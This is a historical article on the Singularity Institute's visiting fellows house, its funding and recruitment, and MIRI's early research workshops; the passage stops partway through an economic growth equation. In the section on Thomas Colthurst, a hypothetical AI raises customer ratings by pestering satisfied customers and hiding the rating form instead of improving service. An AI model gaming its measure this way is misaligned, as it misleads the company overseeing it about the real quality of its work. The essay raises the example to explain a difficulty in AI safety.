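# Singularity Institute visiting fellows and MIRI research workshops, 2008–2014: who came, what they produced and who stayed

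## The Singularity Institute and its search for Friendly AI researchers

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area that studied the dangers of AI more capable than people. In January 2013, after selling its old name and its annual conference, it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Between 2008 and 2014 the institute tried several ways to find people who could help make such AI safe. It housed volunteers as visiting fellows, ran training camps in reasoning, and then held seven invitation-only research workshops on logic, probability and decision-making. The institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) still described it as the only organisation dedicated to reducing catastrophic risks from AI.

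Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, founded the institute in 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. At first they wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, as MIRI recounted in a 2024 retrospective, and around 2003 the institute turned to making such a mind safe. He was its only staff member until 2004. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, wrote in its *2013 in Review* that most of its work from 2006 to early 2013 was outreach, such as Yudkowsky's essays and the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on future technology. The institute was therefore doing rather little research when it took in its first summer interns in 2008.

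The institute was also tiny. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed some of the staff in February 2011, and his notes list four full-time employees. The figures in the notes are rough estimates. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year, the president Michael Vassar $60,000, the chief operating officer Amy Willey $50,000 and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. The institute spent around $500,000 a year, and a single donor, the investor Peter Thiel, had given $250,000 over the previous twelve months. Willey afterwards sent Karnofsky the gross receipts for 2009, which were $631,794. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), an outsider's study of the institute's tax filings, reports that three donors gave $323,000 between them in 2007. In 2008 the institute spent more than it took in, in 2009 it reported a theft of $118,803, and its reserves would not have covered a year's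 work.

When Karnofsky asked whether more funding would let the Singularity Institute do more, the staff answered that they had no immediate plans for it and were still laying the groundwork. Once that was done and they had the right team, they said, the real project could cost several million dollars a year.

### What the team was supposed to build

The institute's main project was to create a Friendly AI. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly" to mean benevolent and described the design features he thought a benevolent mind would need. The institute later used "Friendly AI" to mean an AI that is far more capable than people and has goals that are good for them and stay so as it rewrites itself. Researchers now mostly speak of alignment, which is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

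The possibility that an AI would rewrite itself greatly affected the kind of researcher the institute wanted. An AI that is good at programming could improve its own code, and the improved version could do the same. A mistake about goals in any version could pass to every later one. The staff told Karnofsky that one of their main questions was how to build an AI that keeps the same overall goal while it repeatedly changes its own source code.

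Yudkowsky also thought that safety had to come first in the design. He explained why in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), the transcript of a meeting between the institute and three outsiders. He would have been content to use a well-understood vision system from another project in a Friendly AI, but he was much more pessimistic about adding safe goals to a powerful system whose builders had never planned for them. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the meeting, disagreed. He thought that the more technical work researchers did on safety, the later engineers could add it to a system. Steinhardt's view implied that the institute's research could help ordinary AI projects, whereas Yudkowsky's implied that somebody had to assemble a special team, which he did not expect the rest of civilisation to do.

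Yudkowsky wanted the programmers of a Friendly AI to set up a process that would work out what humanity as a whole would endorse if people thought their values through. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he showed some exasperation in attacking the common misreading that the programmers would write their own moral opinions into the machine. The need for such a process made the task more abstract than it sounds, and part of it was philosophy.

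### A handful of exceptional people

The institute's fullest account of whom it needed came fairly late, in June 2012, when Muehlhauser asked for "superhero mathematicians" in *Building toward a Friendly AI team*. They should have the mathematical ability of a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, because the work would require a lot of new mathematics. They also had to be trustworthy, since he expected most of the work to concern AI designs that could be dangerous if less careful people worked on them. And they had to care enough about the risk to turn down a job at a hedge fund or Google, because anyone who left would take the dangerous knowledge with them. He also wanted altruism, determination and unusual rationality.

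On these assumptions, five brilliant people are better than a hundred competent ones, because each additional person could leak information and the hundred may never find the missing mathematics. Muehlhauser admitted that the number of people alive who met every condition might be close to zero. His solution was to start with mathematical ability, which he thought was the hardest to teach, and train people in the rest.

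LessWrong readers argued about the list at length. One pointed out that the plan seemed to call for a single philosophically minded person, Yudkowsky, surrounded by mathematicians, and asked who would catch his mistakes. That is a serious problem if the hard part is choosing the right thing to prove. A year later, Steinhardt was not sure that mathematicians had the best skills for the work. Another reader, who had won a medal at an international science olympiad, thought the questions there had been fairly easy and saw no sign that medallists were more altruistic or determined than other people. A commenter who had helped choose pupils for SPARC, a summer programme for young people with mathematical talent, defended the contests, saying that they miss many able people but produce fewer false positives than almost any other sign available before a research career begins.

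By the end of 2013 the institute had given up part of the case for a closed team. MIRI now thought it could give much of the research to a broad community as open problems in logic, computer science or philosophy, without mentioning Friendly AI. Muehlhauser still believed that people who worked with Friendly AI in mind made by far the most progress.

### Recruits from a blog

No university trained Friendly AI researchers, and the institute had no obvious place to advertise for them, but it did have readers. Yudkowsky had been writing on the group blog Overcoming Bias since November 2006. In March 2009, according to the EA Forum's history of the site, he used those essays to start LessWrong, a blog that anyone could join. Its members discussed probability, decision theory, the psychology of error and the risks of AI. By August 2011 it had more than 100,000 unique visitors a month, and the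 Singularity Institute called its community a critical source of funding and talent.

In the comments on Salamon's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* (2009), a reader asked why an institute with such an ambitious goal would draw on a mostly amateur pool. The reader thought it should be gathering people from Google, Intel, IBM or DARPA, the US military's research agency.

Yudkowsky replied that these people were "not nearly high-end enough". He wanted a very small group of winners of mathematics and programming olympiads, other young stars, and some older, experienced ones. The professional skills he needed did not exist yet, so he looked for proof of talent and fast learning. He added that nobody could write a job advertisement for such skills, and that LessWrong was probably the closest thing to one.

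This answers the question about job advertisements better than the one about Google. A doctoral student in the same discussion had met plenty of olympiad stars and doubted that skill at small, well-posed problems carries over to building a body of research. The student had also met deeply brilliant people at Google, which was recruiting much the same people with far more money. Yudkowsky said that writing up his decision theory for publication had a lower priority than his book on rationality. Another commenter replied that good technical papers would do more than the book to attract the one-in-a-million people he was after. Muehlhauser made a similar point at the October 2013 meeting, saying that technical work attracted very intelligent people more easily than strategy research did.

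There was little outside evidence that the institute could recognise talent nobody else had certified. In 2011 Karnofsky argued that if the staff had rare insight and ability, they should be able to turn it into achievements that would impress a stranger, and he saw few. The staff called this a fair view from outside and attributed the thin record partly to changes of direction. In MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), Muehlhauser observed that the people who had contributed most to the research had all read Yudkowsky's essays, which seemed to help them. This was only slight evidence for the institute's approach, because it had looked for contributors largely among readers of those essays and had few others to compare them with.

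Yudkowsky's standards also frightened people off. Several readers of the 2009 call remembered a recruiting page of his from about 2002, which suggested that the best programmers on the planet might not be good enough. They had concluded that the institute could use them only as donors. He answered that he had been describing only the final programming team, and conceded that Salamon and Vassar could work with a much wider range of people than he could. Salamon had already tried to counter this impression in the call itself, writing that capable people had held back because they doubted themselves and urging them to apply anyway: "Let us be the one to say 'no'."

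### The hiring funnel

The institute's programmes can be arranged as a hiring funnel with four stages, each with fewer people than the last. People began as readers of LessWrong. Some then became visiting fellows, volunteers who lived in the institute's house with room and board paid, or attended a training camp in 2011. From November 2012, the institute also invited people to research workshops, the third stage. The fourth stage was the research fellows, who were salaried research staff. This last stage stayed almost empty for years. At the end of 2013 the institute had five full-time employees, and Yudkowsky was the only researcher among them.

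Describing the early programmes as a search for Friendly AI researchers is mostly hindsight. In the spring of 2009, the *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns* described the institute as "seeing who's out there" and offered only some possibility of staying on after the summer. Jasen Murray, who ran the fellows programme, and his colleagues told Karnofsky that it had served many purposes, mainly bringing interesting people in for a few months, and had almost paid for itself in donations. Fellows also wrote papers for academic conferences and worked on websites, and the stay was meant to help them think about what to do with their lives. Laying the groundwork for a future Friendly AI team was only one of the programme's aims, so the number of researchers it produced is an incomplete measure of its success.

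The institute came closest to describing a recruitment funnel of its own in June 2012, more than a year after the fellows programme ended. Muehlhauser's plan had five steps: find people with enough mathematical ability, teach them about AI risk and rationality, concentrate on the few who become deeply committed, select the most trustworthy and determined of those, and give them a three-month trial. In a companion post, *Reaching young math/compsci talent*, he proposed a "pipeline" in which every interested young person would always have someone to talk to next.

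The workshops fit the description much better, since MIRI listed finding researchers to hire as the first of their three goals, ahead of introducing outsiders to the problems and making progress on them. In mid-2014 MIRI added that it would choose recruiting over building up a wider field where the two conflicted. Even so, people did not move through the stages one by one. About half of the 23 applicants who attended a workshop in 2013 had had little or no earlier contact with the institute.

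### Timeline

- Summer 2008: the institute starts a summer intern programme.
- March 2009: Yudkowsky founds LessWrong.
- Summer 2009: fifteen LessWrong readers work together in a house in Santa Clara.
- December 2009: Salamon invites visiting fellows to apply at any time of year.
- March 2010: Yudkowsky, Salamon and outside thinkers hold a decision theory workshop, a forerunner of the later seven.
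- March 2011: the visiting fellows programme ends.
- June to August 2011: the institute runs its Rationality Boot Camp.
- November 2012: four researchers meet for a week at the first research workshop.
- Early 2013: the institute becomes MIRI and makes mathematical research its main work.
- April, July, September, November and December 2013: five more workshops follow.
- March 2014: MIRI (2014) announces that two workshop participants, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, have joined its staff.
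- May 2014: the seventh workshop brings together people who have followed the research for a long time.

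## The visiting fellows' house, 2008–2011

The visiting fellows programme began as a summer internship in 2008, and hardly anyone wrote about that first summer. Two people who were there mentioned it on LessWrong more than a year later, but neither described the work. One said they had enjoyed it, learned a lot and still drew on the conversations when writing. Salamon, who handled admissions in the early years, dated the start of the programme to June 2009, when a larger group moved into a house in Santa Clara, south of San Francisco.

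That group came together at short notice. Salamon posted her *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns* on LessWrong in the spring of 2009. The site was very new and had temporarily banned discussion of AI, but her post was an exception because summer, when students could most easily come, was close. She had only rough ideas about what the volunteers would do. They might improve forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive, write papers on how quickly such an AI could pull ahead of people, or try out lessons in rationality. Applicants wrote to her personal email address, and she did the first screening. She was fairly new to the staff, and the host of the Singularity Summit that October introduced her as one of the latest additions to the institute's researchers.

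Fifteen LessWrong readers came. One, a software developer from Sweden, gave up five weeks of holiday to attend and described the stay in a comment on Salamon's next appeal, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*. The developer worked on the Summit's website and on The Uncertain Future, a site that calculates the implications of visitors' own probability estimates for various events. The developer also worked on papers with Carl Shulman, a researcher at the institute, and Nick Tarleton, a fellow, and spent the rest of the time reading, playing games, visiting San Francisco and having long conversations about decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Some of the projects were still unfinished when the developer went home.

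### Applying by email

On 1 December 2009, Salamon opened the programme to year-round applications. Stays lasted from a week to three months, according to her *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010). The institute provided room and board and paid the airfare of anyone who needed it, but the December call offered no other stipend.

People applied by email. In December Salamon asked applicants why they were interested, what skills they had and what evidence they could give of them. They could also say what they might work on. By the following May a CV and a few sentences were enough. If an email looked promising, she worked out the next step with the applicant.

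She had reasoned that looking at one more application took little time, while missing a capable person would be a serious loss. But the time added up. Nineteen people had already written when she searched her spam folder for a missing message, and she was soon apologising for slow replies. One person who wrote on 10 January had still not received a reply when they asked about it publicly. She did not publish how many applicants she accepted.

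Applicants had to meet only three requirements. Salamon wanted people who got things done, who seriously tried to be rational, and who cared about reducing existential risk, meaning the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. Everything else was a bonus, and her list of bonuses changed from one call to the next:

- In the spring of 2009 it began with "dazzling brilliance at math or philosophy", followed by experience of publishing academic papers.
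- In December 2009 management experience, social skills and extraversion came first, and brilliance had dropped to fourth. Salamon had added a legal background, web design and "cognitive diversity", by which she meant any difference from the typical LessWrong reader that might help a person notice what the others were missing.
- In May 2010 she began with start-up experience and the ability to create useful projects in an unstructured environment. Skill at building a community came next, and a tendency to win mathematics competitions appeared fourth.

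The order may mean little, but the additions are more informative because most of them describe people who can run things. A nonprofit with four full-time employees would want such people after a summer with fifteen guests, though Yudkowsky had in mind a tiny team of olympiad winners.

The terms also affected who could come. In her first call, Salamon said she mostly wanted older people who had already had real successes, though she would give special consideration to promising young ones. But a month without pay suits students and people between jobs much better than someone with a career and a mortgage. One reader of the December call said it would be hard to take a month off work with no salary.

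Salamon wanted to hear from people even if they were not ready to come. When an eighteen-year-old who had just left high school without finishing asked her which skills to develop, she asked for an email and gave some general advice for other readers. She advised them to practise weighing evidence fairly when they had strong feelings about the answer, and to learn mathematics, physics, programming or possibly analytic philosophy for the habits of thought. She thought programming was perhaps the most useful because it also earns money. She also recommended people skills, reliability with details and regular exercise, and warned that someone who reasons badly can do harm by acting on large, abstract conclusions.

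She asked everyone to write because people seemed to choose much better ways of reducing existential risk when they talked the choice over with others. The applications therefore gave the institute a list of contacts as well as guests.

### Days in the house

Fellows chose their own work. Salamon's suggestions in December 2009 included research on decision theory and other "non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI", papers on AI risk, popular articles and videos, and improvements to LessWrong's wiki. Fellows could also bring a project with them or invent one.

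Kaj Sotala, who arrived in early April 2010, kept an online diary of his stay. In an interview with another resident in *Travel diary, days 38-47*, he remarked that several people, himself included, had had trouble adapting to a programme in which they could do basically whatever they wanted, though he had since grown to prefer it. The house had just started using a points system, which gave people a rough idea of which projects would be most valuable but still let them pick their own. Neither man explains in the interview how anyone earned points. Some guide to projects was probably necessary, because a volunteer who stayed for three weeks had little time to find something to work on.

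Much of the work was odd jobs, and some of it was keeping other people company while they worked. During Sotala's stay, Yudkowsky came to the house one Monday to ask for help with his book on rationality. He had written the essays behind it as blog posts, with constant responses from readers, and without that feedback the book was going very slowly. He wanted to see whether it would help to have people watch and comment as he wrote. The session produced some text, and he asked Sotala to come to his home on the Wednesday. That day, with Sotala there, Yudkowsky beat his previous record for words written in a day. Sotala went back on the Friday and agreed to two more sessions the following week, though he was not entirely sure why Yudkowsky had picked him.

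Yudkowsky otherwise had little to do with the fellows. Someone who visited for two weeks during the same period wrote that Yudkowsky was not involved in the programme and probably didn't know the visitor was there. This is rather surprising if the house is seen as a place to find his future colleagues, because his judgement of talent mattered most to the Friendly AI team and he hardly ever had a chance to judge the fellows.

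The two-week visitor spent part of the stay writing a LessWrong post and a wiki entry, among people who considered such writing a good use of time. The stay also included rationality exercises, and conversations about AI changed some of the visitor's beliefs. In some ways it was like a long LessWrong meetup.

The house was much like a student house. Someone would cook a pot of food for ten people, the dishes did not always get done, and there was an interesting conversation to join at any hour. At first the house had one car, a manual that only Salamon could drive. The residents were proud of their library. When readers of the December call asked what was in it, a resident who signed himself "House Librarian" posted the catalogue, which he was making by scanning barcodes with his webcam. It also listed the house's Wii games. The house was open to LessWrong readers who lived nearby, and on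 11 September 2010 there was a meetup there for Yudkowsky's birthday.

Nearly everyone who left an account enjoyed the stay, and several said they had learned a great deal. These accounts are not a fair sample, because anyone who had wasted a month there had little reason to say so in public. Most were comments under the institute's own recruiting posts, and some were by people still living in the house.

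### Mike Blume, who left physics

The librarian was Mike Blume. More is on record about him than about any other fellow because Kaj Sotala interviewed him in the spring of 2010. Blume had a physics degree from the University of California at Irvine and was working on a doctorate in experimental particle physics at Santa Barbara when he first heard of the institute. His roommate had recommended the web comic xkcd, which mentioned the link-sharing site reddit, where people were posting Yudkowsky's essays. Blume still considered himself a Christian, and the essays made him very uncomfortable. He told Sotala that the ones on self-deception had made him admit he already knew what he thought about God and had been putting off the conclusion.

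Blume began to post on LessWrong, asking for instance how honest to be with people who wish you ill. Then Salamon and Steve Rayhawk, a fellow who later worked on reviewing AI research, passed through Santa Barbara and held a meetup. The next day Salamon talked to Blume about existential risk. As he recalled, she argued that with billions of lives at stake, a one-in-a-thousand chance of making the difference was worth as much as saving millions of people for certain. He asked the physics office for a leave of absence, moved to Santa Clara for the summer of 2009 and did not go back.

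Salamon's argument multiplies the number of people alive in 2009, nearly seven billion, by a one-in-a-thousand chance of making the difference, which gives nearly seven million lives. The calculation is fine for anyone who judges actions by their average result, but the answer depends on the chance, which nobody had a way of measuring. If Blume's chance was one in a billion, the same calculation gives about seven lives, and a physicist with a salary could have done better by giving some of it to a malaria charity. Salamon thought the chance might be large mainly because so few people were working on the problem that one more could plausibly make the difference, as she wrote in *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*.

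One reader of that call asked her what justified the institute's confidence that it would change the future for the better. Another replied that the institute could guarantee nothing, but a good outcome would be a matter of luck unless somebody took responsibility for it, and nobody else came close to doing so. The first reader then pointed out that the effects of an action are harder to predict the further ahead one looks, so even well-meant work might do harm. If the institute's warnings led to rules that prevented a small, early AI accident, for example, people might grow complacent and let a large one happen, whereas the small accident would have frightened governments into acting properly. Both readers had a point, but neither gave a reason to put the chance at one in a thousand.

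In February 2011 Karnofsky told the staff that some of their supporters had argued that the project would be worthwhile even if its probability of success were infinitesimal. He rejected this argument as Pascal's Mugging, which lets an enormous payoff at minute odds override everything else. The staff agreed with him and did not want people to support them because of a tiny chance of success. By that standard, Blume's move made sense only if his own chance of helping was much better than minute.

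Once he arrived, he found his role mostly by elimination. In his first summer he helped a little with a paper by Steven Kaas and Andrew Hay, learned some economics and enjoyed the mathematical modelling. He concluded that he should not specialise in writing papers, because people like Kaas were much more productive at it. He had always liked computers, so he took over technical support. He set up a private copy of LessWrong where the residents could discuss their projects, and a virtual private network so that people working elsewhere could connect to it. Within a year most of that work was maintenance, and he was handing it over to Louie Helm.

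Blume then decided to earn money, having calculated that a steady job as a software developer would let him pay for the food and housing of two or three full-time interns. To get the experience, he was working without a permanent post for Rolf Nelson, whose start-up, Honest AI, was building a website of excerpts from reviews of popular science books. The site would show the most persuasive praise and criticism side by side. The two wrote the code on their laptops in the sunroom.

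One reader of the December call had guessed that a fellow cost the institute about $1,000 a month. At that rate, Blume was planning to give between $24,000 and $36,000 a year, the higher figure being as much as Salamon earned. He could well have been worth more to an organisation of this size as a programmer in Silicon Valley than as a middling author of papers.

Blume also thought he had changed as a person. Salamon and Nelson had helped him organise himself, which he had always been bad at, and he learned to drive at 24 because the house needed another driver. When Sotala asked what the programme was for, Blume mentioned that Michael Vassar, the institute's president, had compared the house to a university. Blume thought its main purpose was to make people more capable and more rational, and to make them see how hard the problem was. While Yudkowsky hoped to hand the problem to a mind smarter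 than any human, the house would hand it to a large, connected community of able people, who might think of solutions that nobody had yet. Blume believed the programme was good at starting such a community and less good at teaching people to be disciplined and productive.

That is a different aim from finding researchers, and Blume himself was an example of it. He was not an expert on AI risk, and when Sotala asked him about humanity's chances, he deferred to people he considered smarter, who seemed to put the probability of extinction at about 60 per cent.

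### Thomas Colthurst, who came for a month

Thomas Colthurst visited for a month in the summer of 2010. So many people asked him about it afterwards that he wrote up a list of questions and answers. He wrote that he had liked the visit and that the worst part was the sourdough bread.

Colthurst thought of the institute as a "startup think-tank", new and short of money and permanent staff, and for much of the month he did whatever needed doing that day. He helped someone learn to program in C, proofread other people's writing, worked on a grant application to the National Science Foundation, and helped prepare the Singularity Summit, held in San Francisco in mid-August. Salamon had told applicants that the summer's fellows would assist with the summit. Colthurst also went to the talks and particularly liked those by James Randi, the magician and debunker, and Lance Becker, a doctor who worked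 on reviving patients whose hearts had stopped.

He also wrote a rough draft of a paper that applied Goodhart's law to AI. The law, which comes from economics, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody relies on it to control things. Colthurst's example was the link between inflation and unemployment. The US Federal Reserve may observe for years that unemployment is low when inflation is high. If it then tries to lower unemployment by raising inflation, the link disappears, because the old figures came from a time when nobody was changing one to affect the other.

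Colthurst argued that an AI faces a version of the same problem, which gets worse as the AI becomes more powerful. Suppose a company wants an AI to serve its customers well and, because good service is hard to measure, has it aim for high customer ratings. A weak system can raise the ratings only by giving better service. A stronger one may raise them without improving the service, by pestering satisfied customers for ratings and making the form hard for everyone else to find. The company chose ratings because they matched good service under ordinary conditions, but a powerful system can change those conditions. This is a central difficulty in giving an AI safe goals. Colthurst, who described himself as mostly an outsider to AI, was drafting a paper on it within a month of arriving.

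The visit also changed Colthurst's mind about AIXI. He had not realised how important it was, and he left thinking it a fundamental advance. AIXI is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. The agent considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, but it describes precisely what a perfectly general learner would do.

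He had also learned about the climate, and did not expect even extreme global warming to kill everyone within a century. He worried more that a small nuclear war, such as one between India and Pakistan, might stop agriculture worldwide for more than a decade. The climate models of the time suggested that it would, but he would have trusted them more if their code had been open and better written.

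Colthurst and Blume disagreed, in effect, about what an ordinary person should do. Colthurst's list of questions included whether it was far too early to worry about machines that improve themselves. He answered that it was almost certainly not too early for society as a whole, and repeated the institute's comparison with nuclear weapons, which people would have done well to think about decades before anyone built them. But he thought it might be too early for a given individual. Blume had given up his doctorate after hearing much the same case.

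If the aim was to find researchers, the programme got more from Colthurst's month than from Blume's year. Colthurst spent part of his visit on a real problem in AI safety, while Blume tried research for a summer and found that others were better at it. But the institute also needed money and working computers, and Blume provided one and meant to provide the other. Two people are far too few to show whether short visits generally worked better than long ones.

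### Who else was there

Ten people appear by name in published accounts of the house or of the work that fellows did there.

| Person | Period on record | Background and work |
|---|---|---|
| Mike Blume | Summer 2009 to at least spring 2010 | Doctoral student in particle physics; computers, library, programming |
| Steven Kaas | Summer 2009 | Wrote a paper that used economic modelling |
| Andrew Hay | Summer 2009 | Worked on the same paper as Kaas |
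| Nick Tarleton | 2009 and 2010 | Worked on papers with Shulman and the Swedish developer |
| Kaj Sotala | From early April 2010 | Kept the travel diary; helped Yudkowsky with his book |
| Louie Helm | Spring 2010 | Took over system administration from Blume |
| Thomas Colthurst | A month in summer 2010 | Drafted the paper on Goodhart's law; helped with the Summit |
| Peter de Blanc | Early 2011 | Reviewed research on general AI, then wrote a conference paper |
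| Steve Rayhawk | Early 2011 | Worked on the same review, then on a conference demonstration |
| Jasen Murray | By early 2011 | Ran the programme |

The periods are based on when somebody mentioned the person, so the actual stays may have been longer. Kaas and Hay may have lived in the house for only part of the summer, or not at all, since Blume set up his network partly for people who worked remotely. De Blanc and Rayhawk were reviewing general AI, which means AI that can handle most kinds of intellectual task instead of just one.

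The list is clearly far from complete. It includes at most four of the fifteen people from summer 2009. About ten people lived in the house at a time and most stays were limited to three months, so the total was probably several dozen. The institute published short biographies of the summer 2009 group, and Kaj Sotala quoted Blume's, but the record of later arrivals depends on who wrote about themselves. Any count of what the fellows went on to do will therefore overrepresent bloggers and people who stayed close enough to the institute for others to mention them.

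### What the house cost, and how it closed

By February 2011 the programme cost about $15,000 a month, according to Karnofsky's notes of his talk with Murray and other staff. The notes contain two versions of the stipend. In one, every fellow received $1,500 a month plus room and board. In the other, only de Blanc, Rayhawk and Murray did, and everyone else got just room and board. The second is much more likely to be right, because Salamon had told applicants that there was no stipend, and ten stipends of $1,500 would have used up the whole $15,000, leaving nothing for rent. Three stipends came to $4,500, which left about $10,500 for the house, food and flights.

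At that rate the house cost $180,000 a year, more than a third of the institute's spending. The staff said it had almost paid for itself in donations. If they meant the full cost, people who came through the house, or who gave because of it, must have donated close to $180,000 a year. The institute had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous twelve months, including $250,000 from Thiel, so these donations would have made up about 40 to 72 per cent of the income that did not come from him.

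That seems like a lot. The programme may have been cheaper in earlier months, or the staff may have counted gifts from people who would have given anyway, and the notes contain no breakdown. Still, the fellows' plans make a large effect believable. Blume wanted to pay for interns. The Swedish developer returned to the house in late 2009 mainly to look for a programming job in the Bay Area, seemed to have found one, and planned to donate part of the salary. The two-week visitor hoped to succeed in a field of their choosing and give some of the proceeds to reducing existential risk.

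If the house nearly broke even, the institute could afford to run it without finding any researchers. A guest who went home and became a donor was a success, and so was one who wrote good blog posts or repaired the network. This helps explain why Salamon's calls were so broad and why nobody gave the fellows a set course of study. It also means that donations were a poor sign of progress towards a Friendly AI team, because they would have come in even if no fellow had thought about the mathematics. The stipends are better evidence that the institute cared about research, since two of the three recipients were doing it.

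The research had become more technical by then. In the first months of 2011 the fellows were trying to model what it would mean for an AI to be friendly and working on updateless decision theory, in which an agent keeps to the policy that would have looked best before it made any observations. Murray added that they had been revising and formalising the theory, and had looked into ways of raising human intelligence. Some were thinking about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no trace of other civilisations in such a large and old universe, and about what the answer implies for humanity's chances of settling other stars.

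In the autumn of 2010 the programme was looking for volunteers from outside its usual circle to teach the fellows their skills. It was also preparing to move from Santa Clara to a larger, more permanent place in Berkeley. November was its last month in the old house, but the new one was not ready. A LessWrong reader who hoped to visit on 9 January 2011 could not find out where everyone had gone and asked, *Where in the world is the SIAI house?* Someone replied that the fellows had temporary quarters and that Murray could arrange a visit.

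In a comment on Karnofsky's notes, Murray wrote that the programme would end in its current form at the end of March 2011. He told LessWrong's readers that he and his colleagues had learned a lot from running it and would try something different, a ten-week Rationality Boot Camp starting in June.

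## What the fellows wrote, and the training camps that replaced the programme

When Murray announced the Boot Camp in the spring of 2011, the institute had still not finished most of the papers it had advertised to donors more than a year earlier. It had advertised them as part of a fundraising drive, the Singularity Research Challenge. Five supporters, including Rolf Nelson, who employed Mike Blume, put up $100,000 to match other people's donations made by the end of February 2010. Under the rules in MIRI's *Announcing the 2010 Singularity Research Challenge* (2009), donors could choose a grant proposal to support, and the institute was publicly committed to any proposal that was fully funded.

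Donors gave the full $100,000, but most of them did not choose which paper to fund. About $78,000 went to the general fund, and only two papers got the earmarked money they needed. One paper that missed its target was about collective action problems, in which everyone would gain from something but each person would rather somebody else paid for it. One reader gave €35 towards it, and another attributed the shortfall to a collective action problem.

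In June 2011 someone asked in the comments on a LessWrong post, *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, what had become of the papers, and Carl Shulman answered item by item.

| Promised work | State in June 2011 |
|---|---|
| Containing a superintelligence | A conference accepted a paper, but the organisers then cancelled the conference. Daniel Dewey had also written a chapter for an academic book, *The Singularity Hypothesis* |
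| Whole brain emulation and general AI | Shulman and Anders Sandberg had given talks on it and submitted it to a journal |
| Collective action problems and AI risk | Under submission to *The Singularity Hypothesis* |
| Philanthropy and AI risk | An outside author never delivered, and a second had not finished |
| The coherence of human goals | Paper at AGI-10, a conference on general AI |
| Software minds and economic growth | Paper at ECAP 2010, a conference on computing and philosophy, but no journal article yet |
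| Answers to common questions, and introductory web pages | A version of the answers existed, as did a page for academics |
| Grants for visitors | Spent |

Two of the six papers had therefore reached a conference in finished form, and none had come out in a journal. Publication of two older papers, which donors had funded before the Challenge, was uncertain because the journal *Minds and Machines* had dropped the special issue they were meant for.

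Shulman blamed a "substantial planning fallacy" about how easy it would be to get skilled people to make progress on the papers, through the fellows programme and by other means. The planning fallacy is the habit of expecting one's own project to go faster than similar projects have gone. Shulman added that the institute had also failed badly at reporting to donors on the projects.

Academic papers are often late, and the institute could not have prevented a conference from being cancelled, but the house was also a poor place to write papers. Most fellows stayed for three months or less and chose their own work, while a paper can easily take a year to go from first draft to publication. When a fellow went home with a draft half done, someone on the very small staff had to finish it.

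The same discussion includes an estimate from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that worked on many of the same questions, that a postdoctoral researcher cost it about $200,000 for two years. The fellows' house cost nearly that much in one year. But a commenter guessed that the institute had to hire two or three people to get one who was as useful on existential risk as its best researchers, which would put the cost of a good researcher at $400,000 to $600,000. The house also brought in donations.

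### Human goals and software minds

The project on human goals concerned a weak point in coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's plan for an AI that works out what humanity would endorse. The AI would extrapolate what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, then act on the wishes that most of them shared. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later explanation of the idea, gives the easy example that nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips. If people's extrapolated wishes share little else, the AI has little to go on, and nobody had established that they share more.

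Nick Tarleton, one of the fellows, defended the approach in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2010). He argued that programming a particular moral theory into a machine would run into philosophical and ethical difficulties, and that it would be better to build a system that finds out which goals people would want it to have. He also described the parts of the proposal that were still too vague.

In *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010), Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher outside the institute, objected to extrapolating what a wiser person would want. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people, but he actually hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, so a wiser Fred would be horrified by the plan, and Yudkowsky did not count it as part of Fred's volition. Goertzel replaced the murder with a wedding. Fred wants to marry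 Susie, partly for her looks, but he believes sex appeal is no reason to marry and hopes to outgrow caring about it. By the same reasoning, the AI would conclude that Fred does not really want to marry her, and most people would be wary of a machine that told them such things.

Goertzel also pointed out that Fred could grow into many different people, and that the answer may depend on how the AI averages them. He had seen a similar problem in experiments with a reasoning program. When he repaired an inconsistent set of beliefs one at a time, the result was sometimes very different from the original set, even when there was a consistent set much closer to it.

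His alternative was to search for a compact and consistent set of goals and beliefs that fits the evidence and stays as close as possible to what people think now. He believed programmers could already build a small version. But he admitted that it would preserve more of people's faults, and somebody would still have to decide how to average the views of people who disagree.

Steven Kaas and colleagues wrote the paper on software minds, which was probably the one whose modelling Blume had helped with in the summer of 2009. It belongs to endogenous growth theory, in which economists treat new technology as a product of research. Growth then depends on the number of researchers. A human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and train, but a software mind could be copied like any other file. *Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligences*, another paper from the institute, starts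 from the same idea, that a person can be in only one place at a time, while copyable workers could quickly come to dominate large parts of the economy.

A simple textbook version of the reasoning shows why this matters. Let A be the level of technology and R the number of researchers, and suppose that technology improves at the rate

dA/dt = c × R × A^p

Here c is a constant, and p is positive if old discoveries make new ones easier and negative if researchers find the easy things first. With a fixed number of human researchers and p below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as A rises. With software researchers, R depends on how many copies people can afford to run. If that number rises in proportion to A, the equation becomes

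dA/dt = k × A^(1+p)

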